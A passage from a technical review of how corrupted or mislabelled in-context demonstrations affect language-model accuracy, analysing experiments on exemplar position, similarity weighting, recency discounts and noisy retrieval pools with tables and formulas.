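| Qwen2.5 3B, edited | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, filler | 96.8 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 94.9 |

The paper's main text gives 96.4% as Llama 2 7B's accuracy at 0%, but the full results show that this is the model's score without any demonstrations.

The first eight edited exemplars lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 1.5 points, and the last eight lowered it by 23.4. Replacing 24 exemplars with filler lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while replacing them with edited sentences lowered it by 19.7. Both replacements removed the same number of clean exemplars, so the content of the edited sentences must have caused most of the harm.

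Filler also did some harm, though. A prompt with only filler gave 85.6%, about 11 points less than a prompt with no demonstrations. For Qwen2.5 3B, filler did more damage than edited sentences at every ratio except 100%. Edited sentences are therefore clearly more harmful for some models, but not for all.

### Why a flat curve proves little

The flat curve of Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence that the model discounted the edited exemplars. The model also scored 100.0% without demonstrations, as did seven of the other 14 models, so its log-odds may have fallen a long way without reaching zero. For example, with flipped labels, *b* = 5 and Λ = 3, going from no corruption to full corruption lowers the log-odds from 8 to 2. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.9997 to 0.88, but accuracy stays at 100%.

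A perfect score without demonstrations shows only that the log-odds are positive on every query, not that the prior is strong. The smallest Gemma 4 model also scored 100.0% without demonstrations but fell to 83.2% when all 32 exemplars were edited.

The edited queries are more informative because most models found them harder:

| Model, edited queries | No demonstrations | 0% edited | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
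|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8 | 80.8 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 15.8 |

Qwen2.5 32B scored 100.0% on the original queries at every ratio. Its accuracy on the edited queries rose from 37.3% to 85.2% once eight exemplars, a quarter of the total, were edited. Those exemplars influenced its answers to the edited queries, so the model does not simply ignore edited sentences. They may still have influenced its answers to the original queries less, because they resemble those queries less closely.

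The two small models, by contrast, got worse. With all 32 exemplars edited, Qwen3.5 2B answered only 15.8% of the edited queries correctly. On a two-label task, a model that ignored the exemplars and guessed would get about half right, and reversing each of this model's answers would give 84.2%. The edited exemplars evidently influenced the model strongly, but in the wrong direction. Perhaps the model learned that such sentences involve a reversal and applied one reversal too many, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm that.

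Jiang and colleagues tested models on simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item in a list, using 15 demonstrations by default. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the input-output pairs were wrong, then fell quickly.

More wrong pairs in the prompt also made the model's internal states separate one task from another less clearly. This separation, measured by comparing the variation within a task with the distance between tasks, worsened in every layer, even at noise levels where accuracy had hardly changed.

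The 40% figure should not be read as a tipping share for flipped labels. When there are only two labels, all the flipped exemplars support the same reversed rule. Wrong letters can differ from one another and may not support any single alternative, so the correct pairs could prevail even if every exemplar had the same weight.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, and corrected their measures for random variation between answers. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

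GPT-4.1 shows the hidden changes most clearly. Its average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, did not change. But accuracy on individual questions moved by 4.3 points on average, counting gains and losses alike, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points. Across all models and tests, the highest values of these two measures were 13.6 and 53.2 points. The 13.6 does not illustrate a stable average, because average accuracy rose by 8.5 points in that case.

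Zhang and colleagues studied irrelevant context, so their figures do not measure the effect of corrupted demonstrations. But gains and losses on individual questions could also cancel out in the curves of Qiu and colleagues wherever accuracy is below 100%. They added distracting facts to some of the eight exemplars for a set of hard logic problems and shuffled those exemplars' premises. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model's accuracy stayed between 69.1% and 70.8% at every ratio of edited exemplars. The edits may have had no effect on its answers, or they may have corrected about as many as they spoiled.

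### One accuracy curve, many possible weights

Corruption affects accuracy in two steps. The weights convert the nominal ratio into an effective share, and the response curve relates that share to accuracy. An experiment that varies the ratio and records accuracy measures only the combined effect of the two steps.

The results for Llama 2 7B on the original queries show how much this leaves undetermined. The table gives the effective share if an edited exemplar has the same weight as a clean one, a third of that weight, or three times that weight, assuming that exemplars differ in weight only because some are edited.

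| Nominal ratio | Accuracy (%) | *m*, same weight | *m*, a third | *m*, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 98.5 | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 95.0 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 80.3 | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 56.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three assumptions fit the accuracies exactly, each with its own response curve. If edited exemplars have a third of the normal weight, accuracy falls fairly evenly once *m* passes 25%. If they have three times the normal weight, accuracy hardly changes until they have most of the influence, then drops sharply. The first eight edited exemplars could have had 10% of the influence or 50%. Any other weights that make *m* rise steadily from 0 to 1 would also fit exactly. The accuracy curve alone is not enough to determine both the weights and the response curve, and more runs at the same ratios would not help.

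*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far evidence moves a model as the model's log-odds after the evidence minus its log-odds before it. For a prompt with flipped labels, the same subtraction removes one of the unknowns, *b*, and leaves Λ(1 − 2*m*).

If that difference is 2 nats, Λ could be 2.5 with an effective share of 10%, 4 with a share of 25%, or 10 with a share of 40%. A separate run with only clean exemplars would give a value for Λ, but that value applies to the corrupted prompt only if flipping some of the labels leaves the total evidence unchanged, which needs testing.

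## Position in the prompt

If an exemplar's weight depends on its position, moving the corrupted exemplars changes the effective share but not the nominal ratio, and accuracy should change too. Qiu and colleagues tested this with their film reviews. They edited 8, 16, 24 or 28 of the 32 exemplars and compared four placements: random positions, the head of the prompt (the first exemplars), the middle (one centred block) and the tail (the last exemplars, nearest the query). Of the ten models they tested, these three reacted most (accuracy in % on the original queries):

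| Model | Edited | Random | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| | 16 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| | 24 | 88.2 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| | 28 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| | 16 | 96.9 | 91.5 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| | 24 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| | 28 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 97.1 |
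| | 16 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| | 24 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| | 28 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

In their main text, Qiu and colleagues discuss only Llama 2 7B, which did worse with tail placement than with random placement at every number of edited exemplars. They take this as a sign that smaller models are especially sensitive to exemplars near the query (recency bias). But the other two small models show the opposite pattern. With 24 edited exemplars, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.4% when they came first and 97.1% when they came last. Qwen2.5 3B also did worst with head placement at 8, 16 and 24 edited exemplars. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the effect of placement depends on the model.

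When 28 of the 32 exemplars were edited, how much the four clean ones helped depended on their position. With all 32 edited, Llama 2 7B scored 56.9%. Four clean exemplars at the end of the prompt raised that to 70.1%, but four at the start raised it only to 58.1%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% with all 32 edited, 85.2% with four clean exemplars at the end and 92.8% with four at the start.

The largest models' scores hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B stayed between 99.9% and 100.0% in every arrangement, and Qwen2.5 72B between 99.2% and 100.0%. As in the main experiment, their log-odds may have shifted without changing any answers.

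Comparisons with random placement need some caution, because Llama 2 7B scored 80.3% with 24 randomly placed edits in the main experiment, not 88.2%. If both figures are averages over 100 runs, chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap. All three blocks do 7 to 13 points more damage than random placement if the baseline is 88.2%, but if it is 80.3%, head placement does no extra damage and tail placement lowers the score by about 3 points.

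Comparing head with tail placement avoids this problem, but the placement results have no standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, tail placement was 3.6 points worse than head placement when 24 exemplars were edited and 12 points worse when 28 were edited. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy under head placement rose from 83.4% to 85.2% when four more exemplars were edited, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

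### Label order and prompt format

Editing a review also changes its label, so moving the edits changes the order of the labels in the prompt. This could matter because models tend to favour labels that are frequent in the prompt or appear late in it, as *In-context Example Selection with Influences* notes in its discussion of earlier work.

Suppose 60% of the clean exemplars are positive. Editing eight of them leaves about 55% positive labels in the whole prompt, wherever the edits are, so label balance can't explain an average difference between head and tail placement. The difference could still come from label order, because the last eight labels are about 40% positive if the edits are at the tail and 60% positive if they are at the head. This confound disappears if half of the clean labels are positive and their order is random, because the two arrangements then have the same label pattern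 on average.

When accuracy is near 100%, a push toward either label can only lower it, because the push causes errors on reviews of the other class and there are almost no existing errors to correct. A head-tail gap of 14 points, as with Llama 3.1 8B, would still require quite a strong label bias.

The strength of that bias may differ between models. In the models that Gao and Gao studied, about two dozen attention heads make the most recently seen label less likely to be predicted, and without them the models favor it. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) measures label order, demonstration order and demonstration placement as separate sources of bias in tasks with ranked labels.

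A cleaner test would use the same sequence of labels in both arrangements, or edits that leave the labels unchanged. Qiu and colleagues left the labels unchanged when they added distracting facts to logic problems and irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems, but they placed these edits only at random.

Prompt format is a second possible confound. Qiu and colleagues gave the Llama 2 models plain text, but put the prompts for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 into a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. The one model hurt most at the tail therefore also had a different format from the two hurt most at the head. The accuracy of the larger Llama 2 models changed too little to show whether format caused the difference.

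The block of demonstrations can also go in different parts of a chat prompt. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) compare four positions: the start and end of the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the start and end of the user's message. Moving the whole block doesn't change the nominal ratio or the order of the demonstrations.

In the fourth arrangement, the question comes before the demonstrations, so the first demonstration is nearest the question and the last is nearest the start of the model's answer. In Qiu and colleagues' prompts, the last demonstration is nearest both. Corrupting the first or last demonstration in the fourth arrangement could show which kind of nearness matters.

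### One wrong rule among several right ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted a single demonstration and moved it through every position. They used two tasks that models can hardly do without demonstrations. In the first, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication:

```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
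7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

The third of the four demonstrations uses subtraction, and the others use addition. The right answer is 9, but a model that follows the corrupted demonstration answers 3. In the second task, invented words stand for colours and objects. For example, "zandolex" means "purple" in three demonstrations and "blue" in one.

The experiments used two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and prompts of four, six and eight demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the models answered 3% to 8% of the word questions correctly and 32% to 42% of the arithmetic questions, which is close to guessing among three operators. The models' prior therefore gave them little help, unlike in the film-review task. Clean demonstrations raised the scores to between 69% and 100%.

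One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. Accuracy fell even when the prompt contained seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one.

If eight demonstrations have equal weights and one is corrupted, its effective share is 12.5%. With no prior, the additive formula gives a tipping share of 50%, so the corrupted demonstration would have to outweigh the other seven combined to change an answer.

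Unequal weights might explain some of the changed answers, but the additive formula may also fit this task poorly. No single operator fits all the demonstrations, and the prompt includes an instruction to infer the operator from the examples but no warning that one may be wrong. The models also reasoned step by step before answering. If that reasoning is an attempt to account for every example, a model could end up following the one that conflicts with the rest instead of averaging the evidence.

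When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3 4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. The task has only three operators, so a model choosing at random between the two wrong ones would pick the corrupted one about 50% of the time. Both figures are higher than that, so the corrupted demonstration steered the models toward its rule.

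In the arithmetic task, the damage also varied with the position of the corrupted demonstration. This is cleaner evidence of unequal weights than the film reviews provide, because the arithmetic demonstrations are independent and equally informative. But with four demonstrations, the result for each position is based on 60 questions asked in three versions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

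### Later errors and longer prompts

Earlier experiments mostly found that later demonstrations have more influence. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* includes a small study of OPT-6.7B. Nguyen and Wong put 100 examples from a language-understanding dataset into prompts of four, tested all 24 possible orders, and estimated each example's effect on performance at each of the four positions.

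The average size of the effect rose steadily toward the query and was about 2 percentage points larger at the last position than at the first. Effects also varied most at the last position, so both helpful and harmful examples seem to have mattered more there. The study predates most of the models discussed here, and results from four-example prompts are weak evidence about the weights in a prompt of 32.

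Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern on simple tasks. They corrupted one demonstration at a time, and accuracy fell more when the corrupted one came later. The model's internal states also separated the tasks less clearly.

They then measured this separation after each demonstration. The disturbance was greatest at the demonstration immediately after the corrupted one and faded as more correct demonstrations followed. A late error may therefore do more harm because fewer correct demonstrations come after it.

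Order effects also change with prompt length. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) shuffled the same set of demonstrations five times and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. On tasks without reasoning, accuracy varied little, in line with earlier findings that order matters less as demonstrations are added. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations include worked solutions, the variation grew with the number of demonstrations.

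In tasks without reasoning, the order of demonstrations matters less as prompts get longer, which suggests that weights are spread fairly widely in long prompts. If only the last few demonstrations had substantial weight, shuffling would still change which ones those were, even in a long prompt. In reasoning tasks, an early solution may affect how the model reads later ones, and fixed weights for each position would not capture that.

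### A discount for older evidence

A single number can describe a recency effect. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models sequences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails, then on" and recorded the probability of "heads" as the next word. They compared these probabilities with those given by a simple rule for learning a coin's bias.

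The rule keeps two running counts, *α* for heads and *β* for tails, whose starting values express the prior. After each flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount factor *γ* (gamma) and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up:

after heads: *α* ← *γα* + 1, *β* ← *γβ*

after tails: *α* ← *γα*, *β* ← *γβ* + 1

probability of heads = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

With *γ* = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which every flip counts equally and order doesn't matter. With a smaller *γ*, older flips lose weight. For example, suppose the head and tail counts both start at 1 and *γ* is 0.88. After one head, the counts are 1.88 and 0.88, and the probability of heads is 0.68. If a tail follows, they are 1.65 and 1.77, and the probability is 0.48. Without the discount it would be 0.50. It is lower because the more recent tail counts for more than the earlier head.

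Each flip has *γ* times the weight of the next one. In a prompt with *M* flips, the weight of flip *i*, as a fraction of the weight of all the flips, is

*w*ᵢ = *γ*^(*M* − *i*) × (1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*^*M*)

These weights are positive and sum to 1, so they fit the definition of the effective share. Gupta and colleagues fitted *γ* separately for each model. The last three columns of the table apply their values of *γ* to a prompt of 32 exemplars.

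| Model | Fitted *γ* | Weight of the last exemplar | Share of the last 8 | Share of the first 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 9% | 55% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 65% | 3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% | 66% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 99.7% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 53% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
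| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 69% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With *γ* = 0.88, an exemplar's weight halves about every five and a half positions. With *γ* = 0.47, the last exemplar outweighs all the others combined. Models labeled "instruct" were trained further to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues observe that these models generally have lower values of *γ*, but the table compares only three models with their instruct versions. *γ* is lower in the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, and higher in the instruct version of Mistral.

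The discount also limits the total evidence. As the sequence grows, the sum of the two counts approaches 1/(1 − *γ*), which is about 8.4 flips for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9 for its instruct version.

The shares in the table follow from adding up the weights. The last eight exemplars have a combined share of

(1 − *γ*⁸) / (1 − *γ*³²)

For *γ* = 0.88, *γ*⁸ is about 0.36 and *γ*³² is about 0.017, so the last eight exemplars' share of the influence is 0.64/0.983, or about 65%. Each of the first eight exemplars is 24 places earlier than its counterpart in the last eight, so their combined share is 65% multiplied by *γ*²⁴ (about 0.047), or about 3%.

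Corrupting 8 of the 32 exemplars gives a nominal ratio of 25% wherever those 8 appear. According to the discount model, their effective share is about 65% if they come last, 14% if they come in the middle and 3% if they come first. If they are placed at random, it averages 25%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

### Why the coin-flip weights do not carry over

The sentiment results for Llama 3.1 8B contradict this curve. Qiu and colleagues edited the last 24 of 32 exemplars, leaving only the first eight clean. With *γ* = 0.88, the edited exemplars would have an effective share of 97%, so accuracy should have been close to the 66.0% that the model scored with all 32 edited, but it was 97.1%.

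Editing the first 24 demonstrations instead leaves the last eight clean. The discount model then gives an effective share of 35% and so predicts much less damage, but accuracy was only 83.4%. The model predicts the wrong order for any response curve in which accuracy falls as the effective share rises.

Qiu and colleagues tested the instruct version of the model, and the comparison is even worse with its fitted *γ* of 0.47. The effective share would then be 0.2% with the first 24 exemplars edited and practically 100% with the last 24 edited.

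The placement results also allow a comparison of weights without a discount formula, assuming that each position has a fixed weight and that accuracy falls as the effective share rises. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with exemplars 9 to 32 edited (97.1%) than with exemplars 1 to 16 edited (91.5%), so exemplars 9 to 32 must have had less combined weight. Both sets include exemplars 9 to 16, so the first eight exemplars must have outweighed the last sixteen. With *γ* = 0.88, however, the last sixteen would have about 88% of the weight and the first eight only 3%.

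The same reasoning shows that even Llama 2 7B, the model with the apparent recency bias, did not discount early exemplars this strongly. It scored 97.4% with the last 8 exemplars edited and 81.1% with the first 24 edited, so the last 8 must have had less than half of the total weight, which a discount curve allows only if *γ* is above about 0.93. Gupta and colleagues did not fit a value for Llama 2.

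With 24 exemplars edited, Llama 2 7B's accuracy was lowest, at 74.8%, when the edited exemplars were in the middle of the prompt, with four clean exemplars at each end. This also conflicts with the common idea that models give the most weight to the beginning and end of a prompt and the least to the middle, under which the middle placement should have done the least damage.

Fixed weights may be too simple for some of these models. Qwen2.5 3B scored 98.9% with the last 28 exemplars edited, compared with 96.2% with the last 16 edited and 96.8% with none edited. No set of fixed weights can explain these scores if accuracy only falls as the effective share rises.

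The coin-flip task may have led to a low *γ*. In the sequences that Gupta and colleagues used to introduce the discount, the first 50 flips came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from a coin with a 25% chance. After the change, the older flips were misleading, and a good predictor would give them less weight. The order of film reviews in a prompt gives no such reason to discount the older ones. Coin flips also have no input text, so a model can tell one head from another only by its position. Film reviews differ in wording, so a model can give more weight to an early review that resembles the query than to a later one that does not.

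## Similarity to the query and kind of corruption

Position aside, a review may influence the answer more if its wording resembles the query. Kernel regression, the statistical method mentioned earlier, turns this idea into exact weights. For a query *x* and exemplars with inputs *x*ᵢ and answers *y*ᵢ, it gives

prediction = sum of *y*ᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) / sum of *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

The kernel *K* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each exemplar's weight is its similarity to the query divided by the total similarity of all the exemplars, so the effective share is

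*m* = total similarity of the corrupted exemplars / total similarity of all exemplars

### What supports the kernel account

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proposed that language models treat demonstrations in roughly this way. A journal version followed in 2025. Their theorem is about an ideal Bayesian predictor, not a transformer, and it makes several assumptions:

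- The training text comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word from each.
- Every task has its own starting state, and the separator between demonstrations signals a fresh start.
- The tasks produce text different enough to tell them apart.
- The demonstrations are independent samples from the same task as the query.

Under these assumptions, the gap between the Bayesian prediction and kernel regression has two parts. One is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it falls by about half when the number rises from 8 to 32. The other depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text as a whole, and adding demonstrations does not remove it.

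A prompt that mixes correct and flipped labels violates the last assumption, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem's kernel is also an inner product, which can be negative, and negative similarities cannot serve as shares. Transformer attention instead uses an exponential function, which is always positive. Han and colleagues call the match between the kernel and attention a loose analogy.

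They also tested the idea on GPT-J. For each of its 448 attention heads, they averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by the head's attention to each demonstration, and compared the result with the model's answer. On film reviews, the best head matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time according to the text, or 86.4% according to the results table. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched 63% to 84% of answers. Choosing the best of 448 heads after seeing the results makes the idea look more accurate than it is. When they used one head for all six tasks, it matched 62% to 82% of answers.

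The similarity went beyond shared wording. The heads that reproduced the answers best tended to attend to demonstrations after which the model would predict similar next words, although the correlation was not high.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression does not fit two known facts. It gives the same answer whatever the order of the demonstrations, but moving the edited reviews changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 14 points. It also has no prior, so with random labels its average contains no information about the right answer, yet many models still do well. Kernel regression at best describes how the demonstrations divide their influence, and the model's prior has to come from somewhere else.

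### One near-copy among eight exemplars

Suppose the query is "it's a charming and often affecting journey", and one of eight exemplars is "a charming and often moving journey" with the flipped label "negative". Its similarity to the query is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other seven exemplars have correct labels. Four are positive reviews with a similarity of 0.5, and three are negative reviews with a similarity of 0.3. A simple kernel is

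*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = exp(*β* × similarity)

where *β* (beta) sets how sharply the weight falls as similarity decreases. With *β* = 5, the kernel is 90.0 for the near-copy, 12.2 for each positive review and 4.5 for each negative one. These add up to 152.2, so the near-copy has 59% of the weight.

| Sharpness *β* | Nominal ratio *ρ* | Effective share *m* | Probability of "positive" | Probability if the near-copy had the right label |
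|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 27% | 49% | 76% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 59% | 32% | 91% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 93% | 7% | 99% |

A sharper kernel increases both the benefit of a correct near-copy of the query and the harm from a corrupted one. The harm is confined to queries near the corrupted exemplar. For a query with a similarity of 0.3 to that exemplar and 0.5 to each of the other seven, *m* is only 5% when *β* is 5. A single flipped label could therefore cause wrong answers to a few queries while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

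The first row also shows how kernel regression differs from the additive formula for flipped labels. Only one label is wrong, but the probability of "positive" is 50% because the three clean negative reviews also count toward "negative". Kernel regression counts each exemplar only toward its own label, whereas in the additive formula a correctly labelled negative review helps a positive query.

### Copying the label of a similar exemplar

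*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested the extreme case of similarity by including a demonstration identical to the query. On a set of product reviews, GPT-J gave the same label as the duplicate 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. The study's standard prompt had 16 demonstrations, so one wrong duplicate would make up about 6% of them.

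With 16 randomly chosen, correctly labelled demonstrations, GPT-J got about 16% of these reviews wrong. A mislabelled duplicate of the query raised that to 74%, so it must have changed the answer on more than half of the queries. If the other labels were correct and the prior favoured the right answer, the additive formula implies that the duplicate had more than half of the total influence on those queries. But the description of the test does not give the other labels, and if they were random, a smaller share would have been enough to change the answer.

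Exact duplicates are rare, so Lyu and colleagues also compared prompts made of the 16 reviews most similar to the query with prompts made of randomly chosen reviews. Replacing correct labels with random ones hurt performance much more in the prompts made of similar reviews.

This is good evidence that similar exemplars matter more, but weaker evidence that weights within a prompt are unequal. If all 16 exemplars are about equally similar to the query, their weights can still be equal. Λ, the total context evidence, may have grown instead, and a larger Λ makes wrong labels more harmful at the same effective share.

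Another comparison kept the labels random and changed only the sentences. Lyu and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of text, gave them random labels and used them as demonstrations. These are GPT-J's results on the product reviews with the channel method:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| Random sentences, random labels | 77.8 |
| Sentences most similar to the query, random labels | 62.1 |
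| Sentences next to the most similar ones, synonyms of random labels | 80.1 |

Accuracy differed by 18 points across the three sets of demonstrations, even though their labels were equally uninformative. The last row combines two ways to reduce copying. The first is to use a sentence next to a similar one, because it usually has the same subject but different wording. The second is to replace labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the model cannot simply repeat a label from the prompt.

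The harm from similar sentences was less general than this table suggests. The average score over six datasets was 58.5% with similar sentences and 60.7% with random ones, but GPT-NeoX with the direct method scored higher with similar sentences (62.2%) than with random ones (58.9%). The combined remedy still raised the average above that of the most similar sentences for both models and both methods. When Lyu and colleagues disabled the attention heads most responsible for copying, accuracy rose most in prompts with the most similar sentences, which supports copying as the cause of the harm.

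### Resembling the clean exemplars

An edited exemplar can resemble the query, the clean exemplars or both. Qiu and colleagues' format test examined resemblance to the clean exemplars. In their main experiment, a clean sentence such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" differs from its edited version by little more than "can't". In the variant, the clean sentence was just "this film is wonderful", while the edited one still opened with a long phrase beginning "I can't say". Accuracy fell less in this variant at low nominal ratios, perhaps because models discounted the edited sentences more easily.

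However, the variant also made the clean sentences shorter and plainer, which may have brought them closer to ordinary film-review queries. In that case, the clean exemplars would gain weight and *m* would fall even if the model did not treat the edited ones differently. The test did not vary similarity to the query separately, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Another of their measurements does involve the query. For each test sentence, they ranked the original exemplars by word overlap with it, then did the same for the edited exemplars. An exemplar's rank moved by only about three places on average, and the two top-eight lists shared 88% to 93% of their members, depending on the method.

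The ranking compares edited exemplars only with one another, so it doesn't show whether edited and clean exemplars have similar weights. If editing made every sentence 20% less similar to the query, the ranks would stay the same, but in a mixed prompt the edited exemplars would lose weight to the clean ones. Ranking edited and clean exemplars together would be more informative.

### Choosing similar exemplars from a noisy pool

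Programs often select the demonstrations for each query from a large pool of examples, some of which may have wrong answers. A prompt's nominal ratio can therefore differ from the proportion of wrong answers in the pool. If a program draws 8 examples from a pool with 20% wrong answers, and the errors are independent, about one prompt in six contains no errors and about one in five contains at least three.

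Choosing the most similar examples does not change the average nominal ratio if errors are equally common throughout the pool. As with random placement, the average effective share then also stays at 20% if errors do not change the weights, but unequal weights make *m* vary more between prompts. For independent errors with probability *p*,

variance of *m* = *p*(1 − *p*) × sum of *w*ᵢ²

With *p* = 20% and eight equal weights, the standard deviation is 14 points. If one very similar exemplar has 60% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the standard deviation rises to 25 points. Some answers then depend mostly on a single wrong exemplar, and others depend very little on wrong exemplars.

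Real errors may also cluster by question type. If the people who wrote the answers often misunderstood one type of question, a query of that type would retrieve mostly wrong examples. For those queries, both the nominal ratio and the effective share would exceed the pool's error rate.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, measured the effect of noisy pools on six tasks in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing a label. They corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the pool's answers, replacing them with either answers from a different task (irrelevant errors) or wrong but plausible answers written by GPT-4 (related errors).

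In one example, Llama 2 7B copied the demonstration's answer. The query asked for the smallest unit of living things, and the demonstration asked for the smallest unit of an organ. The model answered "Cells", "Earth" or "tissues", depending on which of these the demonstration gave as its answer.

Random and similarity-based selection differed most on GeoQuery, a task that involves turning geography questions into formal database queries. The table gives the percentage of Llama 2 7B's answers that exactly matched the correct one.

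| Wrong answers in pool | Random selection, irrelevant errors | Most similar, irrelevant errors | Random selection, related errors | Most similar, related errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 44.2 | 28.0 | 44.2 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 41.3 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 17.5 | 26.1 | 38.5 |
| 60% | 14.1 | 10.0 | 26.3 | 34.9 |

Choosing similar examples added 16 points with a clean pool, but did worse than choosing at random with 60% irrelevant errors. The score also fell faster than the proportion of correct examples. If the model copied one retrieved answer, 20% errors should lower the score by about a fifth, but they lowered it by 38%. Wrong examples evidently spoiled some answers even when correct examples were probably in the prompt.

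GeoQuery was an exception. On the other five tasks, similarity-based selection still scored slightly higher at 60% irrelevant errors, and both methods kept about the same fraction of their clean score, from roughly a quarter to a half depending on the task. One would expect this if selection left the average effective share unchanged. GeoQuery may differ because geography questions often vary only in a place name, which would make near-copies common.

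Gao and colleagues found a clearer contrast in two classification tasks with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Wrong labels barely affected accuracy with randomly chosen demonstrations, but lowered it substantially with demonstrations similar to the query. This may partly explain why Min and colleagues, who also chose demonstrations at random, found that random labels had so little effect.

With noisy pools, prompts with eight demonstrations generally scored lower than prompts with two, whereas with clean pools they generally scored higher. Adding demonstrations from the same pool doesn't change the expected share of errors, but it increases the prompt's total influence.

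### Filtering the pool

Filtering can lower the nominal ratio while keeping the demonstrations similar to the query. Gao and colleagues' method uses perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. It compares each selected example's perplexity with that of its four nearest neighbours in the pool. If the example ranks among the higher ones, the method replaces it with the closest neighbour that does not. On GeoQuery with 60% irrelevant errors, this raised the score for similarity-based selection from 10.0 to 24.4, but it lowered the score by about one point when the pool was clean.

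The method relies on most neighbours being correct, so it works less well as errors become more common. Averaged over four tasks, it improved similarity-based selection by 10 points when 60% of the answers were irrelevant errors, but by less than 1 point when 90% were.

In *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed a score that does not depend on clean neighbours. They divide how unexpected an answer is after its question by how unexpected it is on its own, so a common phrase does not look correct merely because it is common. They then compare this ratio with its average for the same question paired with other answers, which corrects for subjects the model handles poorly.

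For example, suppose an answer has a loss of 2 nats per word-piece after its question and 4 on its own, a ratio of 0.5. If other answers to the question have an average ratio of 0.9, the score is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A mismatched answer would score about 1. Liang and colleagues remove the examples that probably belong to the low-scoring group, then select demonstrations as usual. They report results that are often comparable to those from a clean pool, even at very high error rates.

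### The same number of errors, different harm

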